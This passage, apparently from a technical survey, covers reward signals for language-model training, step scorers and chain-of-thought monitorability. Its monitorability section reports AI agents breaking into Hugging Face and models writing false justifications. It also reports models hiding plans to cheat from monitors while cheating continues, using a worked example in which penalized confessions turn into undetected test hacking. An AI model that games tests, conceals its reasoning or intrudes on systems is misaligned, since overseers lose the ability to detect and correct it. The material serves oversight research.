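| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO also raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, by 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO. All the reward schemes in this table could use the same model families and problems, so how training used the scores mattered at least as much as having them. The gains over GRPO are modest, though, and about two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's lead came from a single competition. Each training step took about 10% longer with VPPO than with GRPO.

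The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the error, which led the models to split their work into many small steps. A large step with a mistake near its end earns nothing, but the same text cut into five steps may earn a reward for the first four. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by not rewarding the last stretch of text before the error, a stretch as long as the question. They found this length by experiment and acknowledge that the method still depends on the model's own step markers.

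### Getting more from a judge

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, avoid step boundaries altogether by dividing a judge's verdict among the tokens of a response. The judge decides whether the response meets a criterion, such as advising a patient to see a doctor. A backward pass through the judge then gives the gradient $g_t$ of its verdict's log-probability with respect to the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$. If $R$ is the reward for meeting the criterion, the token's share is

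$$r_t=R\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},\qquad b_t=g_t\cdot e_t$$

where $\tau$ controls how evenly the reward spreads. The value $b_t$ approximates how much support the verdict would lose if the token's vector were zero. The shares always add up to $R$, so a longer response can't earn more just by having more tokens.

The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.5 with Grad2Reward and 39.5 with GRPO using the undivided verdict. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.1 with Grad2Reward and 47.8 with GRPO. A second grader from another developer also rated Grad2Reward higher. Using a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the Qwen model's score only to 45.9.

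In Grad2Reward, a token's credit depends on its position as well as its quality. Each token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, so later tokens have smaller returns. If a group of responses were equally good and each response's reward were spread evenly over its tokens, the second half of each response would get a negative advantage. The gains suggest that the method works despite this.

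Grad2Reward beat PURE and two other methods based on process reward models on four of six mathematics benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one. Zhang and colleagues didn't include outcome-only GRPO, so the comparison can't show whether any of these methods improves on a plain checker.

### Scoring a step with later steps in view

A learned scorer usually judges a step using only the text up to that point. This can make some correct steps look wrong, such as an odd substitution that only becomes useful three lines later. GPRM also takes in the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps. It checks whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make good use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps answer the question.

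The later steps made a large difference to GPRM's performance. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on ProcessBench with all the information, 56.3 without the later steps and 61.1 without its earlier verdicts. Further training raised its score to 74.3, level with an earlier 7-billion-parameter scorer but well below o1-mini's 87.9. On PRMBench, however, GPRM scored 73.9 and o1-mini 68.8.

Reading later steps takes little extra computation when the solution is already complete. In ranking eight answers, it used 16 percent more tokens and raised average accuracy from 47.8 to 50.0. In a search that chooses one step at a time, the model first had to complete every candidate, which used 72 percent more tokens and raised accuracy from 48.6 to 55.0. GPRM would suit reinforcement learning well because the solutions are complete before scoring, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it there.

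The scorer can also rely too much on the later steps. In its reinforcement learning stage, GPRM keeps continuations of a wrong step only if they end in a wrong answer. This trains the scorer to associate wrong steps with wrong answers, so it may do worse on a wrong step that happens to lead to a right answer. Sampled completions also produce wrong labels in this case.

### When step rewards have beaten outcome rewards

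Step rewards have the best chance of raising accuracy when the model learns little from rewards for final answers. On hard mathematics, for example, every attempt in most groups may fail. In a long document, a right answer doesn't show which of many passages mattered. Where outcome rewards already worked well, as in the chess experiments, step checks improved the reasoning but not the result. Better reasoning can still be worthwhile if people will read or reuse the steps.

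The successful methods of 2026 also kept the outcome in the reward. VPPO, VPS and MAVEN all score the final answer or move, and Grad2Reward only divides up a verdict on the whole response. When step scores replace the outcome, the model can gain more from the scorer's mistakes. The successful methods also limit what additional steps can earn, by fixing the total, averaging over predetermined claims, capping actions or leaving a stretch before the error unrewarded.

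These four training experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek's judgement concerned a much larger model and training run, so these results don't overturn it. But they weaken the claim that reward hacking is inevitable, because each group trained past the point where summed scores had caused a collapse. When a problem set has reliable answers and the model succeeds regularly, outcome rewards remain the simpler choice.

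### Testing a step scorer

Before training, a developer can measure how often the scorer finds the first error in solutions that people have labelled. The developer should report results for faulty and faultless solutions separately, because a scorer that approves everything is perfect on the faultless ones. The test problems should be as hard as those in training, because a scorer can do worse on harder problems. The Math-Shepherd model, for example, had a ProcessBench score of 48 on school mathematics but 24 on olympiad-level problems. The test should also include solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, to detect a scorer that has learned to predict whether the answer is right instead of checking the steps.

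A developer can check whether a reward formula favors padding by making small edits to a solution. Splitting one step into three, restating the question, adding a true but irrelevant fact or renumbering the steps shouldn't raise the total reward. The developer should test these edits on the complete formula, because even sensible scores for individual steps can reward padding when they are added up.

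Another quick check is to have a step scorer rank several answers to each problem, then compare the accuracy of its top choices with that of majority voting. In the GPRM experiments, majority voting over eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.0 percent across six mathematics benchmarks. Five of the nine step scorers did worse, one tied, and the best reached 51.0 percent. At least one of the eight answers was right 61.4 percent of the time, so even the best scorer failed to pick a correct answer on many problems that had one. A scorer that does worse than majority voting is a poor candidate for a training reward, though doing better doesn't prove that it will stay reliable when a model is trained against it.

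During training, people should plot the number of steps and the average step length alongside the reward. If the reward and the number of steps rise together while accuracy on new problems stays flat, the model is probably padding its solutions. As with any judge, people should also check the scorer on fresh solutions as training goes on. Shuffling the step scores within each solution gives the same kind of control run as shuffling RLP's rewards.

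## Keeping reasoning readable when training rewards it

Step scorers and reasoning rewards use the chain of thought to get better answers, but people who oversee models also use it as evidence of why a model acted as it did. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, its reasoning may show whether it misread the instruction or ignored it, which is often unclear from the action alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that the investigation would have been greatly hindered without the chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

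A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it how the model behaved, for instance whether it cheated. A chain of thought that leaves out half the model's reasoning but includes "let's hack the test" isn't fully faithful, but a monitor, usually another language model, can still detect the cheating from it.

### Why models reason in text

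*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writing in a personal capacity.

Models write out their reasoning partly because some tasks require it. In a Transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through a written token. If each step of a calculation takes one layer, a 60-layer model has to pass intermediate results through its text at least three times to complete 200 steps in sequence. Models also often think out loud from habit on tasks that don't require it, but training can weaken this habit more easily.

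Neither reason guarantees that a reader will understand the text or find the part that reveals misbehavior. A model could in principle use words with private meanings, although pretraining on human language makes it likely to use their ordinary ones.

### The case for supervising process

The safety argument for rewarding steps is older than today's reasoning models. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organization working on automated literature review, contrasts systems trained on results with systems in which a person can judge every step. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each was randomized, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements help.

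Ought argues that process-based supervision works for questions whose outcomes take decades to appear, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a later discussion, traces the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano and notes a newer name for it, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The argument assumes that the steps people inspect are the ones that produce the answer. This is largely true in Ought's design, because separate components each do a limited part of the work. But a single model writing a long chain of thought may reach an answer before the first step and then write steps that support it. Scoring those steps, as process reward models do, is therefore a weaker check on how the answer was produced than what Ought proposed.

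Ought also acknowledged that training a whole system on one overall measure can almost always improve that measure, but can make the system's parts harder to interpret. Its example is MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training optimizes all the components together for reward, this component doesn't have to represent the world in a way people can interpret.

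In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows how they reached their answers. It gave the models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

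These percentages may understate faithfulness. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

### Penalizing bad intentions

Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing chains of thought that reveal a plan to cheat can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the general problem that rewards based on a monitor's verdicts can reinforce misbehaviour the monitor misses.

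An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. A model attempts a hard programming problem, and training rewards any program that passes the tests unless the reasoning admits to cheating. The last column shows the mix after one round of keeping only rewarded responses:

| Response | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1% | 1 | 20% |
| Cheats and says so | 45% | 0 | 0% |
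| Cheats without saying so | 4% | 1 | 80% |
| Fails | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Cheating has risen from 49 to 80 percent of responses, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning now detects none of it. If the model had solved the problem honestly 20 percent of the time and failed less often, honest solutions would have made up 83 percent of the final responses. The penalty is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can rarely solve properly, where reward hacking also offers the largest gain in reward.

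Hu and colleagues propose an alternative called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack, training confines the update to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this prevented even hacks that the monitor missed, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a suite of tests in which one model does a task and another answers a question about its behaviour. Some tests plant a hint and ask whether it changed the answer. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it tried to exploit its reward. The score combines two rates:

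$$g^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

On this suite, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were nearly or completely empty. When the models' reasoning was equally long, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In those two, the planted information influenced Astra's answer, but Astra often gave a reason that seemed unrelated to it.

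Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse. Separate tests by OpenAI and UK AISI compared two abilities that make reasoning less dependable as evidence:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about how to reason, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
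| Mathematics solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 min | 30.9 min |

The instructions in the first two rows included avoiding certain words and using only lowercase letters. OpenAI's figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to disguise it. If a model needs less written reasoning to solve a problem, there is also less for a reader to check.

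Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier evidence from open models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that rewards from automatic checkers reduced this control more than tenfold in those models. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought didn't cause Astra's increase, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't either. The cause is still unknown, though the increase was correlated with the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

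These results don't show that Astra misbehaves more often. OpenAI found it more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions, and the most worrying results came from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection. When a task required written reasoning, Astra couldn't hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was better than Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

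Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame reports that in a UK AISI security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only a record of the actions, and 51 percent when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain why the miss rate rose. Plausible excuses in the reasoning could have raised it, as could blind spots shared by models from the same family. In OpenAI's own suite, however, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with actions alone.

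### How each training signal affects the reasoning

**Multi-token heads** have little direct effect on the written reasoning, because their loss applies to existing text. They train a model to prepare internally for its next few words, which might slightly reduce how much it needs to write down. The main experiments measured accuracy and speed, so they don't show whether this happens. The same is true of future summaries.

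**Vector and concept targets** can take reasoning out of text, depending on what the model feeds back to itself. NCP-ArchPreview computes its concepts from tokens it has already written, so it still has to work through a long calculation in words. A model that feeds its own vectors back as input can continue a calculation without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a model might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. Translating the vectors into sentences would help only if the translation preserved the details that matter.

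Changing the architecture can have a similar effect without a new prediction target. A looped Transformer runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Four passes through 60 layers allow 240 sequential steps, enough to finish the 200-step calculation above without writing any intermediate text. According to press reports, Astra uses this design. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about the readability of Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further.

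**Outcome rewards** don't score the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make it look innocent. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect the reasoning to contain things that the model would conceal in its final answer. But the model isn't rewarded for keeping its reasoning complete or readable either, and the reasoning of earlier models trained on outcomes sometimes drifted away from ordinary English.

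Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to score well with a reward model may change both. A penalty for long responses, like the one in DAPO, discourages the model from writing out its full reasoning. Even using the reasoning to find and fix loopholes has an effect over many training runs, because the loopholes that remain are the ones that models exploited without mentioning them.

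**Prediction-gain rewards**, such as RLP's, favour thoughts that make the true text more probable. Readable explanations, lists of keywords and private shorthand can all do this, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Thoughts can also disappear, as they did when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on proofs. Methods that use the reference answer to assign credit, such as GeneralThinker, could encourage the model to justify an answer instead of working it out.

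**Step scores** most directly shape how reasoning looks. For example, the chess model that Kim and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge learned to sound thoughtful. Rule-based checks of factual claims are safer because a persuasive tone can't influence them. In the same study, such checks kept the models' moves consistent with their analysis. This consistency doesn't prove the analysis is faithful, since a model could pick the move first and write an analysis to match.

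### What developers do

In reinforcement learning guidelines published on September 29, 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only training. Monitors may still read the reasoning to detect and stop dangerous behaviour, as long as their verdicts aren't used as rewards.

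Developers can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that some graders saw chains of thought during the training of models it later released. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The exposure was limited, though, so the result doesn't show that heavier grading would be harmless.

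OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It has since proposed that developers meet shared safety standards before their models cross set capability limits, with a focus on monitorability at the first limit. The proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which depends only on the next-token loss, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

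Other developers have said less about what their graders see. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2025 position paper, but their signatures don't commit their employers. The paper recommends that developers publish monitorability results and consider them in training and release decisions. GRAFT, which appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog, is a research proposal, not a company rule. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard.

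### The case for training the reasoning directly

Reasoning can become less readable even when graders don't score it. Astra is the best example so far. OpenAI reports no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, yet monitorability fell. UK AISI could generally follow the reasoning but found it more compressed than in earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers may need to intervene during training to keep reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate unreadable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of direct supervision could make models substantially safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

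The effect of rewarding readable reasoning probably depends heavily on what the reward measures. Penalizing bad intentions creates an incentive to hide them, while rewarding clear wording doesn't do so directly. But a model could earn a clarity reward with a clear explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. OpenAI is looking for training methods that make reasoning easier to monitor without rewarding concealment, but has not yet announced one that works. Until someone tests a clarity reward on tasks where hidden cheating can be measured independently, keeping reasoning out of the reward is the better default.

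Measuring clarity is already useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains enough to reach the answer (coverage). These ratings take little computation. A developer who also used them as a reward would need a different measure to check the result.

### Questions to ask about a training run

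A list of everything and everyone with access to the chain of thought should include graders, reward models, format checks, length penalties and human raters, as well as staff who use the reasoning to repair training tasks. OpenAI's accident showed that a written policy isn't enough. A simple test is to swap the reasoning between two responses with identical answers and actions. A grader without access to the reasoning should give the same scores, apart from any randomness in its scoring.

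The effect of training on the reasoning depends on what the reward measures. Rewarding only the final answer leaves the reasoning mostly unconstrained, while a length penalty shortens it and a judge that scores each step affects its style. If the reward drops when a monitor flags misbehaviour, the developer should check for that misbehaviour with a method that doesn't rely on the monitor, such as running hidden tests on the finished program.

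**What did the developer measure before and after training?** The developer should run the same tests, with the same monitor, on the starting model, several checkpoints and the final model. The monitor should see the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and both together, because Astra's results moved in different directions depending on what the monitor saw. OpenAI has released much of its test suite and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, so other developers can make similar comparisons.

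The developer should also sort monitoring results by the length of the reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 40 percent when it is short. If the share of short reasoning grows from 20 to 60 percent, overall detection falls from 80 to 60 percent, even though the monitor does as well as before at each length. Detection falls here because more of the reasoning is short, which is a different problem from reasoning that stays long but becomes misleading. The developer should also count empty chains of thought and test what the model can do without writing any reasoning. If monitorability declines partway through a run, Korbak and colleagues suggest that the developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

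## Choosing, ordering and combining the signals

The choice of training signal depends on readability, what information a developer has for scoring, how much computation the scoring takes, and what the model can already do when training starts. Most large models now train on several signals in turn, so their order matters too.

### The signals side by side

| Signal | What training scores | How often | What it needs | Usual stage | Main failure |
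|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | The true next token | Every position | Text | Pretraining to fine-tuning | Ignores how serious an error is |
| Several tokens | The next few true tokens | Every position | Text, extra heads | Pretraining | Can hurt small models |
| Summary or concept | A summary or vector of later text | Every position or small group of tokens | Text, often a second model | Pretraining | Targets too noisy or too easy |
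| Checker | The final answer or program | Once per response | Known answers or tests | After fine-tuning | Passes for the wrong reason, or no passes at all |
| Reward model or judge | The whole response | Once per response or pair | Human comparisons or a strong model | Post-training | Over-optimization |
| Feature matching | Likeness to real text | Once per rollout | Example responses | Fine-tuning | Copies errors in the examples |
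| Prediction gain | How much a thought helps predict text | Once per thought | Text | Between pretraining and post-training | High cost, shrinking thoughts |
| Step scores | Each reasoning step | Once per step | Step labels, sampled completions or rules | Reinforcement learning | Padding and scorer errors |

The fastest way to narrow the choice of training signal is usually to consider what each one requires. Signals that need only text can be used almost anywhere, while a checker works only with tests or known answers.

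### What each signal costs

Researchers commonly estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about $6N$ operations, with $2N$ to compute the prediction and $4N$ to compute the gradients for the update. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ is the number of active parameters.

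| Training | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,024-token text | 1,024 × 6N | 6,144N |
| Eight 1,024-token responses | 8 × 1,024 × (2N + 6N) | 65,536N |
| Eight such responses with a KL penalty | 8 × 1,024 × (2N + 2N + 6N) | 81,920N |
| Eight 200-token thoughts before one token | 8 × 200 × (2N + 6N) | 12,800N |

The eight responses take about 11 times as much compute as the text and provide eight scores, compared with 1,024 token losses from the text. The KL penalty adds $2N$ per token because the reference copy must also process each response. Zhang and colleagues include this addition, so they count each response token as 5/3 of an ordinary training token.

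Of these signals, thoughts take the most compute per token of text they cover. Ordinary training on the one token they help predict takes $6N$ FLOPs, and the eight thoughts take about 2,100 times as much. With 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens each, the ratio is about 44,000. This explains why RLP rewards only one position per document.

These figures can be far too low. If a developer discards four out of five groups of responses because the responses in each group all passed or all failed, each useful token takes $5 \times 2N + 6N = 16N$ instead of $8N$. Updating the model four times on each batch raises the total to $2N + 4 \times 6N = 26N$. A judge with ten times as many parameters needs $20N$ to process each token alone. The estimate also omits processing the prompt, running tests, paying people for labels, and the part of a Transformer's computation that grows with the length of the text.

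Two training methods that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time. Generating text one token at a time often leaves hardware partly idle, which training on known text avoids, so developers should record both operations and hours.

### How pretraining affects the return on rewards

To study how the stages depend on one another, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where every move has a checkable value. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted the success rate with

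$$R = f(L_{\text{pre}}) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining loss, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher success rate after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in size with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster.

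Shen and colleagues fixed the total computation and found that small budgets were best used mainly for pretraining, while the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5 to 32 percent. These shares apply to success with one attempt. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation.

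The models' move probabilities help explain the difference. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

The same pattern appeared in mathematics, in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model saved between 10 and 200 billion tokens. All the checkpoints came from one main pretraining run, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a lower loss from that of more data. The formula also fails once a model nears the top score on a test.

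A low pretraining loss is a less reliable guide when models trained on different objectives. *Diversity or Precision* changes how strongly next-token training reacts to the true token. Written as a policy gradient, the ordinary loss gives the true token a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and gives every other token 0. The modified reward is

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

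With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary training, and the reward for a token with a probability of 0.25 is 4. Setting $\beta=-0.25$ raises the reward to 4.4 and concentrates probability on the true token. Setting $\beta=0.5$ lowers it to 3.3 and leaves more probability for the alternatives. A separate setting penalizes tokens outside the model's 100 most likely.

The experiments used models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters, trained with 500 billion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. The settings reached similar perplexities in pretraining, but their results after reinforcement learning differed. On the two smaller models, $\beta=-0.25$ consistently beat $\beta=0.5$ in average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64. Penalizing unlikely tokens worked best on the 10-billion-parameter model.

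The models trained with $\beta=0.5$ quickly lost their variety during reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter, although one might expect a model that starts with more varied output to explore better. But the benefit of concentrating probability may depend on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model with only pretraining averaged 31.4 percent over 19 benchmarks with $\beta=-0.25$ and 31.6 percent with the ordinary loss.

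### Dividing a budget between mid-training and rewards

Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal computation, using their synthetic arithmetic problems. Pretraining had covered problems with up to 10 operations. Both later stages used the same mixture, mostly problems with 11 to 14. The best split depended on the goal:

| Goal | Best split of computation |
|---|---|
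| 11–14 operations, one attempt | 80% mid-training, 20% rewards |
| 15–20 operations, one attempt | 20% mid-training, 80% rewards |
| 15–20 operations, 128 attempts, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 20% mid-training, 80% rewards |
| 15–20 operations, 128 attempts, budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more | All rewards |

Mid-training therefore helped more with problems like those in the training data, while rewards helped more with harder ones. The percentages won't carry over directly from such small models to a large one.

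A large gain from reinforcement learning can also be a sign of weak pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues put more of the harder problems into pretraining, the final models improved but gained less from reinforcement learning. The score after the last stage is therefore a better target than the gain from any one stage.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests choosing mid-training data that teaches the skills reinforcement learning will need, rather than data that most improves benchmark scores beforehand. The evidence from full-sized coding agents is still limited. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with 100 billion tokens of mid-training solved 63.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, compared with 61.2 percent without mid-training. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0 and 60.4 percent.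 With only one seed and 20 steps, the experiment can't show whether mid-training helps a model learn more from rewards.

### When to start using rewards

Developers usually fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning, but a model can learn from rewards much earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

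This seems to conflict with the chess study, where starting rewards too early wasted computation, but the two studies asked different questions. Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, however much computation that took, while Shen and colleagues split one computing budget between pretraining and rewards. Rewards can therefore work early even when more pretraining would be a better use of the same computation.

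Starting reinforcement learning early is also unreliable. When it began after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some seeds failed to improve, and the 18 percent figure comes from runs that succeeded. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which was also rewarded. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while using a 4-billion-parameter model raised scores before and after reinforcement learning by similar amounts.

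Bansal and colleagues also found that the order affects how many different problems a model can solve. Applying rewards directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Applying them after fine-tuning on one solution per problem raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They attribute the drop to fine-tuning, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues saw GRPO lower pass@256 below a base model's score. The early checkpoints in Bansal and colleagues' study were weak, so they had more room to improve with 32 attempts than a mature base model has with 256.

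Fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning at pass@32 when the fine-tuning data had about 23 solutions per problem instead of one. But fine-tuning on either dataset lowered scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

A developer who fine-tunes before reinforcement learning needs to test when to stop. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the fine-tuning data. Training collapsed in the runs that started after 1 and 16 passes. The paper recommends choosing a checkpoint by its pass@k and the length of its responses.

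Training can combine signals instead of applying them one after another. Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at each step. Among methods with one solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues combined two rewards, weighting the answer at 0.2 and the steps at 0.8. On problems harder than those in training, adding step scores raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 percent. Their steps came from a known solution graph that a program could check exactly, so such a high weight may not suit a learned scorer.

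### Signals in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models and shows how one developer combines the signals. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token.

DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens with the next-token loss and one extra prediction module, whose loss weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1, as in DeepSeek-V3. In mid-training, DeepSeek added data from agents (models that act by using tools).

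DeepSeek then trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It fine-tuned each specialist first, then trained it with GRPO. Rule-based checkers or tests scored the tasks that allowed them. For other tasks, the model itself scored responses against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning also trained it to judge better. DeepSeek reports that this needed few human labels. But because the same network writes and judges the responses, the same weakness could affect both the responses and their scores.

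The last stage combined more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and a specialist, its teacher, gives its own probabilities for every token along the way. Training minimizes

$$L=\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose the student gives `set` a probability of 0.25 in the second-largest-number problem, and the coding specialist gives it 0.90. If there is only one alternative, the loss at that position is

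$$0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.90}+0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.10}=1.19$$

The student therefore trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a target at every token, as in next-token training. If one teacher of the same size processes each response, the compute is about $10N$ per token, the same as GRPO with a KL penalty.

A less demanding version scores only the token the student wrote. In the example, the score would be $\log(0.90/0.25)=1.28$ for `set` and $\log(0.10/0.75)=-2.01$ for the alternative. DeepSeek found such estimates noisy and often unstable, so it compared probabilities over the full vocabulary.

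DeepSeek used on-policy distillation in place of a stage in which its previous model had learned from rewards for many domains at once. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence of multi-token prediction over 27 trillion tokens, reward training for specialists, and distillation from several teachers. *MOPD* reports that this kind of distillation outperformed both mixed reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on text that the student hadn't written. The finished models show that the signals can work together, but not how much each one contributes.

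### Testing whether a signal helps

A fair test needs two baselines. The first trains on the same data without the new signal. The second does too, but gets extra training so that its total computation matches the method's. Suppose a method generates eight 1,000-token responses to each of 10,000 problems. That is 80 million tokens at $8N$ each, which is as much computation as ordinary training on about 107 million tokens. The second baseline should get that extra training, preferably on the best text available.

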